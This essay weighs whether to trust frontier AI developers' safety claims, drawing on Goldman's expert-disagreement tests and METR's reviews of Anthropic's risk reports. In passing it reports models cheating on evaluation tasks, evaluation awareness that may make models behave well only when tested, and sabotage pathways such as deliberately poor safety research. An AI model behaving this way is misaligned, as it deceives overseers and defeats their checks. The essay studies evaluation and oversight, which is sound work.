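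Weak testing usually makes a model look less capable than it is. If an inexperienced outsider fails to find a dangerous ability, that tells us little, and a developer who agrees that the ability is absent needs separate evidence for it. If the outsider finds one despite a clumsy setup, the developer should have to explain the result, perhaps by showing that the model cheated. So outsiders' inexperience is generally a better reason to discount their reassuring results than their alarming ones, although METR's 13-hour estimate shows that errors can also make a model look more capable than it is.

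The critics' own mistakes are probably better evidence for deference. Stein-Perlman, who had studied Anthropic's framework more closely than almost anyone outside the company, accused the company of passing off a danger threshold as a mere warning line. An Anthropic employee told him he had misunderstood. Another reader compared the documents and found the employee basically right, and Stein-Perlman withdrew the charge. Someone who simply trusted Anthropic would have reached that conclusion sooner, but would have missed a possible flaw that the other reader noticed while checking. The five tasks in the warning test might be as hard as those defining the threshold, in which case the test would give no advance warning.

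### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He examined five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their interests, their track records, appraisals of their expertise, and the agreement of other experts. The same kinds of evidence apply fairly directly when a developer calls its model safe enough and an outside critic disagrees.

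A layperson often can't judge technical arguments directly, but can watch how the debate goes. If one side answers every objection and the other can't, that is some evidence that the first side knows more. Goldman warns that quick and polished answers may show only debating skill. Anthropic did well on this test in the dispute over the warning line and less well in the one over auditing. But a layperson can't tell whether a developer has replied confidentially or not replied at all, which is the same problem as with assurances about what happens in private.

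Agreement counts only if the people who agree are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let S mean that the model is safe enough, D that the developer says so, and C that a colleague agrees. Together, the two opinions multiply a reader's odds on S by

$$\frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid \text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(C \mid D, S)}{P(C \mid D, \text{not } S)}$$

Suppose the developer declares 90% of safe models safe, but also 30% of unsafe ones. When it declares a model safe, the odds that the model is safe triple, so a reader who started at 50% should move to 75%. A colleague who agrees with the company 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, adds no evidence, and neither do a hundred such colleagues. If an outside reviewer agrees with 80% of the company's correct verdicts and only 20% of its mistaken ones, the reviewer's agreement would multiply the odds by another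 four, taking the reader to about 92%. The figures are invented, but they show why one independent check can be stronger evidence than a whole department's agreement.

Insiders don't all agree. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic and written of it and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were caught in a race to be first. One resignation doesn't tell us what most of the staff think, but it does mean that someone who wants to defer to people with inside knowledge has to decide which of them to believe.

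Appraisals by others only slightly strengthen the case for deferring to developers. Developers' researchers have excellent credentials in machine learning, but building models well is a different skill from judging whether they are safe. The Frontier Model Forum itself describes accreditation for outside assessors as at an early stage. The published appraisals are lukewarm. No company got better than a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's July index, and METR agreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions but found the evidence for it inadequate.

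Developers do worst when judged on conflicts of interest. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias needn't explain the whole gap, since companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs. A frontier developer has a more direct conflict of interest than those researchers, because it designs the tests, interprets the results and sells the product.

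Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down. Karnofsky, who was inside the company, said he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, and he expects honesty to be easier now that a bad finding no longer triggers a pause. That seems plausible, but the change removes only one source of pressure. The company could still lose customers and face new regulation if it reported that a model was dangerous. Critics have interests too, such as attention and donations, though they usually have much less money at stake in a single verdict.

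Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Some of a developer's claims also become checkable in time, such as that its safeguards will withstand attack or that its test environment is sealed off. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against OpenAI's record on claims about sealed test environments. Promises are even easier to check. Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it wouldn't keep its earlier commitments, but argued that breaking them had made future trust harder.

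Claims about catastrophe are much harder to test against outcomes. A developer with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have a 77% chance of getting through five years without one, compared with 95% if the yearly chance were 1%. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence about which of these risks a developer poses. It is reasonable to trust a company on narrow claims that others will soon be able to check, such as a score on a public benchmark. The claim that the risk of catastrophe is low is among the least suited to deference, even though it matters most.

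### Whether criticism punishes the careful

Karnofsky extends Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. He argues that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks that demanding large sacrifices for small safety gains can backfire, because staff who find a rule unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. Even *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* (2026), a forum post that calls for vastly more pressure on developers, concedes that pressure could reduce transparency if it falls disproportionately on the more transparent companies.

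These are good reasons for critics to compare companies and to criticize silence as well as bad answers, but weaker reasons for holding back criticism. Most criticism doesn't ask a company to stop while its rivals continue, and a careful company can gain from a comparison, as Anthropic does when it ranks first on a scorecard. Critics who want to go easy on careful companies must also first identify them, which they can't do by taking each company's word for it.

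### Jobs, friendships and donations

Some people may also defer to developers for career reasons, regardless of the evidence. AI safety is a small field in which the developers are also the most attractive employers. *Have we already lost* (2026) estimates that Anthropic already used more of the field's talent than any other organisation in 2024, and that it had a clear majority by 2026. Another forum post, *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety*, suggests that many safety advocates quietly hope to work at Anthropic or another developer, and so won't publicly denounce a future employer. They might only keep quiet at first, but holding a low opinion of a company while applying to it is uncomfortable, and some presumably come to think better of the company as a result.

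Friendship can have the same effect even when no one wants a job. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* compares outsiders' trust in developers with developers' trust in their models, and argues that in both cases people are reassured by good personalities and by how little has gone badly wrong so far.

Money may strengthen these ties. According to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026), Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and much of the staff's giving is likely to reach organisations that evaluate AI companies. The post argues that even if everyone is honest, donors who share an employer, a social circle and a financial interest will tend to favour groups whose work is compatible with the company's plans, and groups that want the company to stop will grow more slowly. Karnofsky acknowledges a version of the problem, listing employees' friendships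 and possible donations among the reasons Anthropic has found it hard to identify an impartial reviewer.

Defenders of deference can fairly reply that people may apply to Anthropic because they have looked into it and think it is careful, in which case the good opinion came first. Friends of the staff also have real evidence about whether the staff are honest and take the risks seriously. But honest people can run bad tests, and knowing them socially is almost no evidence of whether a model would hide its abilities.

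None of these posts measures how much deference the ties produce, and accusing a particular person of being bought is usually unfair and impossible to prove. It is more useful to ask someone who trusts a developer what evidence they rely on and what would change their mind. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* offers a testable version of its suspicion. It predicts that within five years, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits, and that groups recommending binding limits on frontier AI will see below-average growth. Its stated conditions for being wrong are that more than half the money comes from outside the industry and that the groups' findings lead to binding constraints on Anthropic.

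## The case for detailed technical review, and how one is done

The main argument for detailed technical review is that a specific fault in a specific claim gives a developer something to fix, concede or rebut, and outsiders have a fair chance of seeing which it does. General complaints are easier to ignore. If a critic writes that Anthropic's testing isn't rigorous enough, Anthropic can agree that the science is young, say it is working on better tests, and change nothing. METR made a more specific criticism in spring 2026, when it pointed out that Anthropic had counted sixteen negative answers to a survey question, although one of the sixteen people had never directly answered it. Anthropic could correct the count, produce the missing answer, or leave a published error uncorrected.

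A specific objection is useful even when the company can rebut it, because the reviewers find out that they were wrong, which critics who call a company reckless rarely do. A draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that Anthropic hadn't explained why Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately.

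Detailed review can also show that a true conclusion rests on bad evidence. This matters even when everyone agrees that a model is safe, because the developer will probably use the same kind of evidence for its next model. If a method would produce the answer "very low" whatever the actual risk, the company will get no warning when the risk rises. It is better for reviewers to find such faults now, while a mistaken report is unlikely to lead to disaster.

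A detailed technical review doesn't require a contract with the developer. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and most people who discuss it will only know its conclusion. If more people who work on AI safety read these reports and published which steps of the argument they accept and which they don't, developers would have to argue more carefully, and one reader might catch what another had missed. But these reviews take a lot of work. METR's first full review took ten weeks from the first draft to publication, and hardly anyone will do that in their spare time.

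### How METR reviews a risk report

METR worked out its method in 2025 on a report that Anthropic wrote as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy. That report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's deployed models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a catastrophe.

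The reviewers begin by splitting the report into claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) separates the overall conclusion from three general claims about the model and from nine "risk pathways", which are ways that sabotage by a model could set up a later catastrophe. In one pathway, a model does deliberately poor work on safety research, and in another, a model distorts decisions inside a major government. METR also treats it as a claim that low risk on all nine pathways means low risk overall, because the argument would fail if the list left out an important pathway.

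METR then rates each claim in three ways:

- Adequacy of information: has the developer explained its evidence clearly, or are there gaps it could easily fill?
- Analytical rigor: does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer as confident as the evidence allows?
- Agreement: does METR believe the claim, given evidence from the report or anywhere else?

Because agreement has its own rating, METR can accept a claim and still mark down the argument for it. It also grades each objection as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim but doesn't overturn the key conclusion, and a critical issue probably would. A page full of "significant issues" therefore doesn't mean that METR has rejected the report, though readers might think so. METR found no critical issues in its October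 2025, March 2026 or May 2026 reviews.

The reviewers also question the company's staff, mostly in a shared chat channel. In 2025, METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment depended on, including that Anthropic had never seen the model perform badly on purpose in tests, and that METR knew of every unusual feature that could make the model more capable. METR couldn't publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let its own employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with the checklist. One interview is weak evidence, but the possibility of more may encourage a company to answer honestly.

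The checklist exposed one mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Researchers read that text for signs of bad intentions, and training that rewards or penalises its contents makes it less trustworthy as evidence. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and attributed the error to internal miscommunication that came to light only through METR's questions.

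METR judges redactions on four criteria: how much the developer has removed, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether it has fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing text matters to any of METR's disagreements. In March 2026, METR examined five passages that Anthropic had removed. It agreed that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, but it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage. Anthropic had labelled another passage as removed for "public safety reasons", and METR wanted a more accurate label because it thought the passage also concerned operational security. In the pilot review, METR had asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed about differences in capability between its models, and the final report included a summary.

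A redaction check covers only text that the developer wrote and then removed. Anthropic also told METR many things in private messages that never appeared in any version of the March report, and METR did not assess whether the public should have been told them. The May report contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, but it relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see.

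The last step is to publish. For the pilot, METR commented on several drafts but published only its review of the last one. It noted in a footnote that an earlier version of the review had listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, compared with 3 and 9 in the published one. Readers could see that the report had improved, but not what had been wrong with it. In both March and May 2026, METR instead published two reviews, one of the original report and one that took account of Anthropic's revisions. METR (2026) recommends the review of the original, which gives a better idea of how well the developer argues before anyone helps. Anthropic had the right to redact both pairs of reviews and could have vetoed them.

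### The survey behind "very low"

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the clearest example of what this method can find. Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research was very low, based mainly on a survey of sixteen of its staff. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software and tools. According to the review, the most reassuring answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

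That option can't tell a tiny risk from a large one. Imagine one company where every researcher thinks the chance is 1%, and another where every researcher thinks it is 40%. If they answer honestly, the researchers at both companies will all choose the lowest option. As evidence for one situation over the other, the result is worth

$$\frac{P(\text{16 lowest answers} \mid \text{all think 1\%})}{P(\text{16 lowest answers} \mid \text{all think 40\%})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

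and a ratio of 1 leaves the reader's odds exactly where they started. Surveying 1,600 people instead of sixteen wouldn't help. A 40% chance of replacing a junior researcher might still mean a very low risk of catastrophe, if such a model would almost never cause one. But Anthropic didn't argue for that, because it had chosen to focus this part of the report on what the model could do.

The sixteen answers also weren't all negative at first. METR noted in its March review, which covered some of the same evidence, that three people first said the replacement was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR accepted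 that all five had changed their answers. While preparing the May review, it learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true but doesn't amount to a negative answer.

Following up with only these five also biases the result toward reassurance, because people who misread the question had a chance to correct their answers only if those answers were too alarming. METR called this a minor issue. It had seen summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

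It had other objections to the survey:

- The title named the danger level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and the key question sat in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and these had made it doubt that people can judge such effects on their own work accurately. It was especially doubtful about people who hadn't used the model for long.
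- Sixteen is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked sixteen researchers at random and all of them had said no, this would happen about one time in twenty at a company where 17% of researchers disagreed.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't fully automate AI research, and that the risk was therefore low. METR replied that AI could be dangerous without full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for every other field, assuming that dangerous automation would show up there first. METR thought this was probably right but needed a supporting argument, perhaps a comparison of how models and human experts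 perform in several fields.

METR's ratings of the three central claims show where it thought the reasoning broke:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very near the point of fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
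| The risk of catastrophe from such automation, in any field, is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

METR accepted the premise and the conclusion that the risk was very low, but wasn't sure that the conclusion followed from the premise. Its own reasons for agreeing were mostly missing from the report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a risky field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how its staff used it, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

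This is a fair way to reach a conclusion about Opus 4.6, but it wouldn't have helped anyone decide whether to release the model, because months of uneventful public use can only come after a release. The same evidence is missing for a model a company uses only internally. METR explicitly did not extend its conclusion to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections. The company would make clear that one respondent had never directly said the chance was below 50%, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements in the question, since leaving it out slightly overstated the result. METR therefore dropped one significant and one minor issue from its updated review. Four significant and three minor issues remained, including the useless lowest option. Anthropic could quickly edit its report of the survey,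 but fixing the survey itself would require running it again. Because developers tend to resolve the easy objections first, counting resolved objections can overstate their progress.

For future surveys, METR suggested offering an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model. Beyond surveys, it recommended tracking figures that might reveal an acceleration early, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power. These changes would take little effort, and readers of the next report can check whether Anthropic has made them.

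### What changed between the reviews

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and agreed each time that the risk was low, but the evidence behind those conclusions varies widely.

| METR's review | Material beyond the public report | METR's conclusion on risk | After Anthropic's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, checklist, written answers, one staff interview | Very low | Issues fell from 23 to 12, including some new ones |
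| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Very low but not negligible | METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues |
| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Private supplement and correspondence | Very low, but the report doesn't establish it | METR dropped 1 significant and 1 minor issue |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the August report | Low | METR changed no conclusions |

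In 2025, METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was strong enough to support the report's main conclusion. In March 2026, it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. The three reviews cover different models and two kinds of danger, so they aren't strictly comparable, but METR relied more each time on what had happened since the model's release and less on Anthropic's evidence.

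Part of the reason is that the models became too capable for the tests. In the pilot report, Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR agreed, but warned that ruling out dangerous abilities in later models would require harder and more realistic tests. Four months later, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy, so it fell back on its survey. This was one of METR's two major objections in March. METR thought someone could still build tests that put an upper limit on what current models can do, so Anthropic couldn't simply say that a survey was the best available.

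The other major objection was about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR raised this as a significant issue in 2025, but was less worried because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. In March 2026 it became METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how often the model recognised them as tests or how its behaviour changed when it did. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

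METR had some evidence of its own that Anthropic's assessment was missing things. When it measured how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. It warned that the comparison is rough because it used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models. METR argued that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught some fairly mild misbehaviour, and so might also have missed something worse. It didn't think the cheating showed that Opus 4.6 had dangerous long-term goals.

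In its August 2026 report, Anthropic relied less on a single assessment than it had before. It gave four reasons for thinking that severe, widespread and undetected misalignment was very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training its current models had received, and the alignment assessment. It said two of these made such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons are more convincing than one strong reason that reviewers have already questioned, provided the same flaw wouldn't undermine them all. The report also includes a review by Claude itself, which shouldn't be counted as an outside opinion.

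METR's review of this part of the report was much less thorough than its earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. After Anthropic commented, they made small changes to their wording and method but kept their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. This agreement deserves less weight than METR's agreement in March, when it had answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had much greater access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again accepts that risk was low but finds it plausible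 that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A developer's private answers can make a reviewer more or less worried. In March, METR was worried that some of the tasks used to train Opus 4.6 might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for this, and told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had then looked over the unscanned tasks and found nothing that seemed more worrying than in the rest. METR reduced the objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted that an experiment with a worrying result had methodological problems, so the model was probably less capable than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught. That seems right, because an error that makes a model look dangerous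 is still a sign of weak checking.

All of these reviews depend on Anthropic telling the truth. In the pilot, METR had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and it said its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the process. METR can catch honest mistakes and poor reasoning, which were the faults it found.

### Reviewing from public documents

Outsiders without special access can use a similar method. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) did so in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which examines three system cards from spring 2025. The cards reported tests of whether OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They compared the reporting of each test with STREAM, a standard that all three researchers had helped to write. Under STREAM,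 developers should report, for instance, how many questions a test contained, who graded the answers, and how well human experts did.

For most tests, two of the three researchers first judged separately whether the card satisfied, partly satisfied or failed each relevant criterion, and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, and voted in the few cases where they couldn't. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing.

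No card did well throughout. On its best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Counting the best result from any company on each criterion, the three at least partly met 16 of 23, so each could have improved a good deal by copying the others. The companies published these cards before STREAM existed, so the scores are more useful as advice than as a verdict on the companies.

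STREAM mainly measures whether a developer has described its tests, and a well-described test can still be a bad one. But checking the descriptions led Reed and colleagues to three cases where a missing detail changed, or could have changed, what a reader would conclude:

- OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave them its harder version, where the model has to find every correct answer. There o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden an improvement, although SecureBio only published its recommended method after OpenAI had released the card.
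- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When the researchers added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One comparison was uneven, because the experts had taken a harder version.
- Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons but gave no example. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for planning and reasoning, which would matter a great deal to someone estimating the danger.

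Reed and colleagues found seven criteria that none of the cards met. No card included a sample question, a full description of how the testers had drawn out the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. METR made a related complaint to Anthropic in March 2026, asking for falsifiable claims about which abilities a model would need for sabotage. A developer that commits to such a claim before testing will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

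One person can usefully review a single claim. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, examines a finding in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where the model treats a situation as a test "and lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". It found this in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema credits Anthropic with measuring the problem and admitting that it lowers confidence in the results, but points out that the card contains almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, but the 43% is much less worrying if the model merely remarked on the test and carried on. Anthropic could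 address this with a further experiment, which any close reader of the card could have requested.

Most published reviews of a developer's own risk argument concern Anthropic, because it regularly publishes long ones. Work on other developers usually takes a different form. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Google, Meta and OpenAI took part alongside Anthropic, is METR's own assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR's progress report for June (METR, 2026) lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, which is a test of the model. Parts of the method have been applied to other developers. METR had already used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5, and Reed and colleagues held three developers to the same criteria. Still, counting the faults in published reviews would make Anthropic's arguments look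 worse than its rivals' because the rivals have mostly given reviewers less to check.

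## The case against reviewing on developers' terms

Some people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe think METR's reviews do harm even when every finding is correct. They object to the terms, under which the developer writes the report, decides which risks to discuss, and often controls what the reviewer can publish. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report, Anthropic had the right to redact or block their review, though it did neither. Opponents say that an outsider who accepts these terms has conceded that the company may keep building more powerful models and decide for itself when to stop.

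Much of this criticism comes from campaigners. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) describes designing a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to tell lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction, because most had never heard of it. Alfour has also made the fullest case against outside evaluations, singling out METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

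### Who has to prove what

The case starts from experts' disagreement about how to make advanced AI safe, when it will arrive, and how likely it is to kill everyone. If people who disagree about so much still warn of extinction, caution is the sensible default, so a company should have to show beyond reasonable doubt that its work won't end in disaster before it continues. Evaluators instead let the company carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous.

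The case starts from a concern about the risks of rapid AI development that few people close to the work would dispute. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow development. Beth Barnes, chief executive of the evaluator METR, told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% risk of an AI takeover would be too much to impose on the world to get AI's benefits sooner.

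Disagreement among experts is a reason to err on the side of caution only if too much caution would do less harm than too little. An older forum post, *Shifting the burden of proof*, argues that it would, because excess caution would delay the benefits of safe AI by a few years or decades, while too little could lose society everything. The post adds that a dangerous model might hide its intentions from testers, and that outside auditors will probably always have less money, expertise and access than the companies they examine.

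An invented example shows how much depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that 10 of the next 100 models are dangerous. Outsiders can demonstrate the danger in 6 of the 10 and never raise a false alarm. Developers can make a convincing safety case for 30 of the 90 safe models and, by mistake, for one of the dangerous ones.

| Rule | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
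| Release unless outsiders show danger | 90 | 4 |
| Release only if the developer shows safety | 30 | 1 |

Putting the burden of proof on developers stops three additional dangerous models and holds back 60 safe ones. This would be a bad rule for spam filters, but an obviously good one if each dangerous model had a real chance of killing everyone. So disagreements about the burden of proof are often disagreements about how likely and how bad the worst outcome is. Better science would make the choice matter less, because there would be fewer models that nobody could prove either safe or dangerous.

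For now, the opponents have the stronger scientific case. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because someone with better tools might succeed where a tester failed. The UK AI Security Institute says it doesn't aim to certify any system as safe. If outside testers find no dangerous abilities, their result therefore can't show that a model is safe enough, regardless of who has the burden of proof.

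Showing that a model is dangerous is also expensive. One evaluator told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that testing responsibly for serious hacking ability would mean buying details of unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. When the evaluator raised this with a frontier company, the company suggested that its model could look for flaws on the open internet instead. If the company had to prove its model safe, it would have to pay for a proper test.

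Tests just before release may also come too late. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that releasing a model to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators now want outside testing during training. They are conceding a good deal to the opponents, who have long said that much of the danger arises during a model's development.

The claim that evaluators *moved* the burden of proof is less convincing. In most countries a company can build whatever the law doesn't forbid, and people who want a new law have to persuade legislators to pass one. If METR closed tomorrow, developers wouldn't have to prove anything more than they do now. Evaluators might still make the present arrangement look respectable. *Shifting the burden of proof* reports that people have said companies should be allowed to deploy models as long as ARC Evals (now METR)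 couldn't find anything wrong with them. That is a bad inference from a test, and evaluators should correct it whenever they hear it. But the post also supports evaluation work and argues that developers should carry the burden, so the two are compatible.

The argument also fits capability tests better than technical reviews. Someone who reviews a risk report asks whether the developer has shown that the risk is low, and can answer "no" without proving that the model is dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the opponents want. METR gave such an answer in May 2026, when it found that Anthropic's report didn't support its own conclusion about automated research.

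They have a good answer to this, though. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly on its own evidence, so an outsider filled the gap in the company's argument. If the law had put the burden of proof on Anthropic, a report that failed to show low risk would have kept the model off the market, whatever METR believed. METR cannot keep a model off the market. It did put the failed argument first in its summary and its own agreement with the conclusion last, which is probably the most a reviewer can do without a law.

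### Better than the others

Opponents also dislike comparisons between developers. Suppose the public would accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, one company's plan leaves a 5% chance, and a rival's leaves 10%. The first company would rank higher even though its risk is fifty times what the public would accept, and a reader who sees only the ranking may think the company is responsible.

In an exchange with Zach Stein-Perlman, one critic of Anthropic granted that the company was better than OpenAI but asked whether that was the standard to aim for. The critic thought outsiders should be able to ask a company not to build machines that might kill everyone, or at least to show first that it was pretty sure they wouldn't. Stein-Perlman replied that it was a mistake to judge a company in isolation, because if Anthropic didn't build powerful AI, someone less careful would.

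Both have a point, because they answer different questions. Someone choosing between two job offers, or a government choosing a supplier, has to compare the companies that exist. Neither comparison shows whether anyone should be building these systems. The argument about less careful rivals is also suspiciously convenient, since every developer can make it about the others.

Another participant said a more defensible company would say publicly that neither it nor anyone else had a credible plan. It would explain that it was keeping up with its rivals only on the off chance of making a good outcome slightly more likely, and say that everyone, itself included, should stop. The participant wouldn't have fully trusted even that company. The standard is demanding, but a company could meet it while staying at the frontier.

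Graders can reply that comparing developers doesn't require praising them. The highest-scoring developer got 34% from SaferAI and a C+ from the Future of Life Institute. These grades are hard to read as endorsements, although a company can still tell the public that it came first.

Outsiders can also compare a company's actions with its promises. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's November agreements with four independent assessors because nobody had forced the company to sign them. But he also pointed out that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, so readers wouldn't conclude that OpenAI had done enough. People who publish rankings could likewise state plainly whether the best plan is good enough.

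### Borrowed credibility

Critics also accuse reviewers of safety-washing. Even a critical review can improve a developer's reputation, because people who don't read the review are reassured that outside experts examined the developer's report. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about its models' capabilities and safeguards. That is a reasonable use, but it also shows why a developer might want outside evaluations.

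METR has tried to dispel the idea that it oversaw the leading developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described its work on those models as informal pilots. The correction was honest, but METR had to make it because people had already seen its name and assumed it had done more checking than it had.

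Greater access can make readers depend even more on a reviewer's reputation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR discloses this at the top of the page. Trusting METR is better than trusting Anthropic, provided METR is independent, but a reader who accepts the conclusions is still mostly relying on that trust rather than checking the argument.

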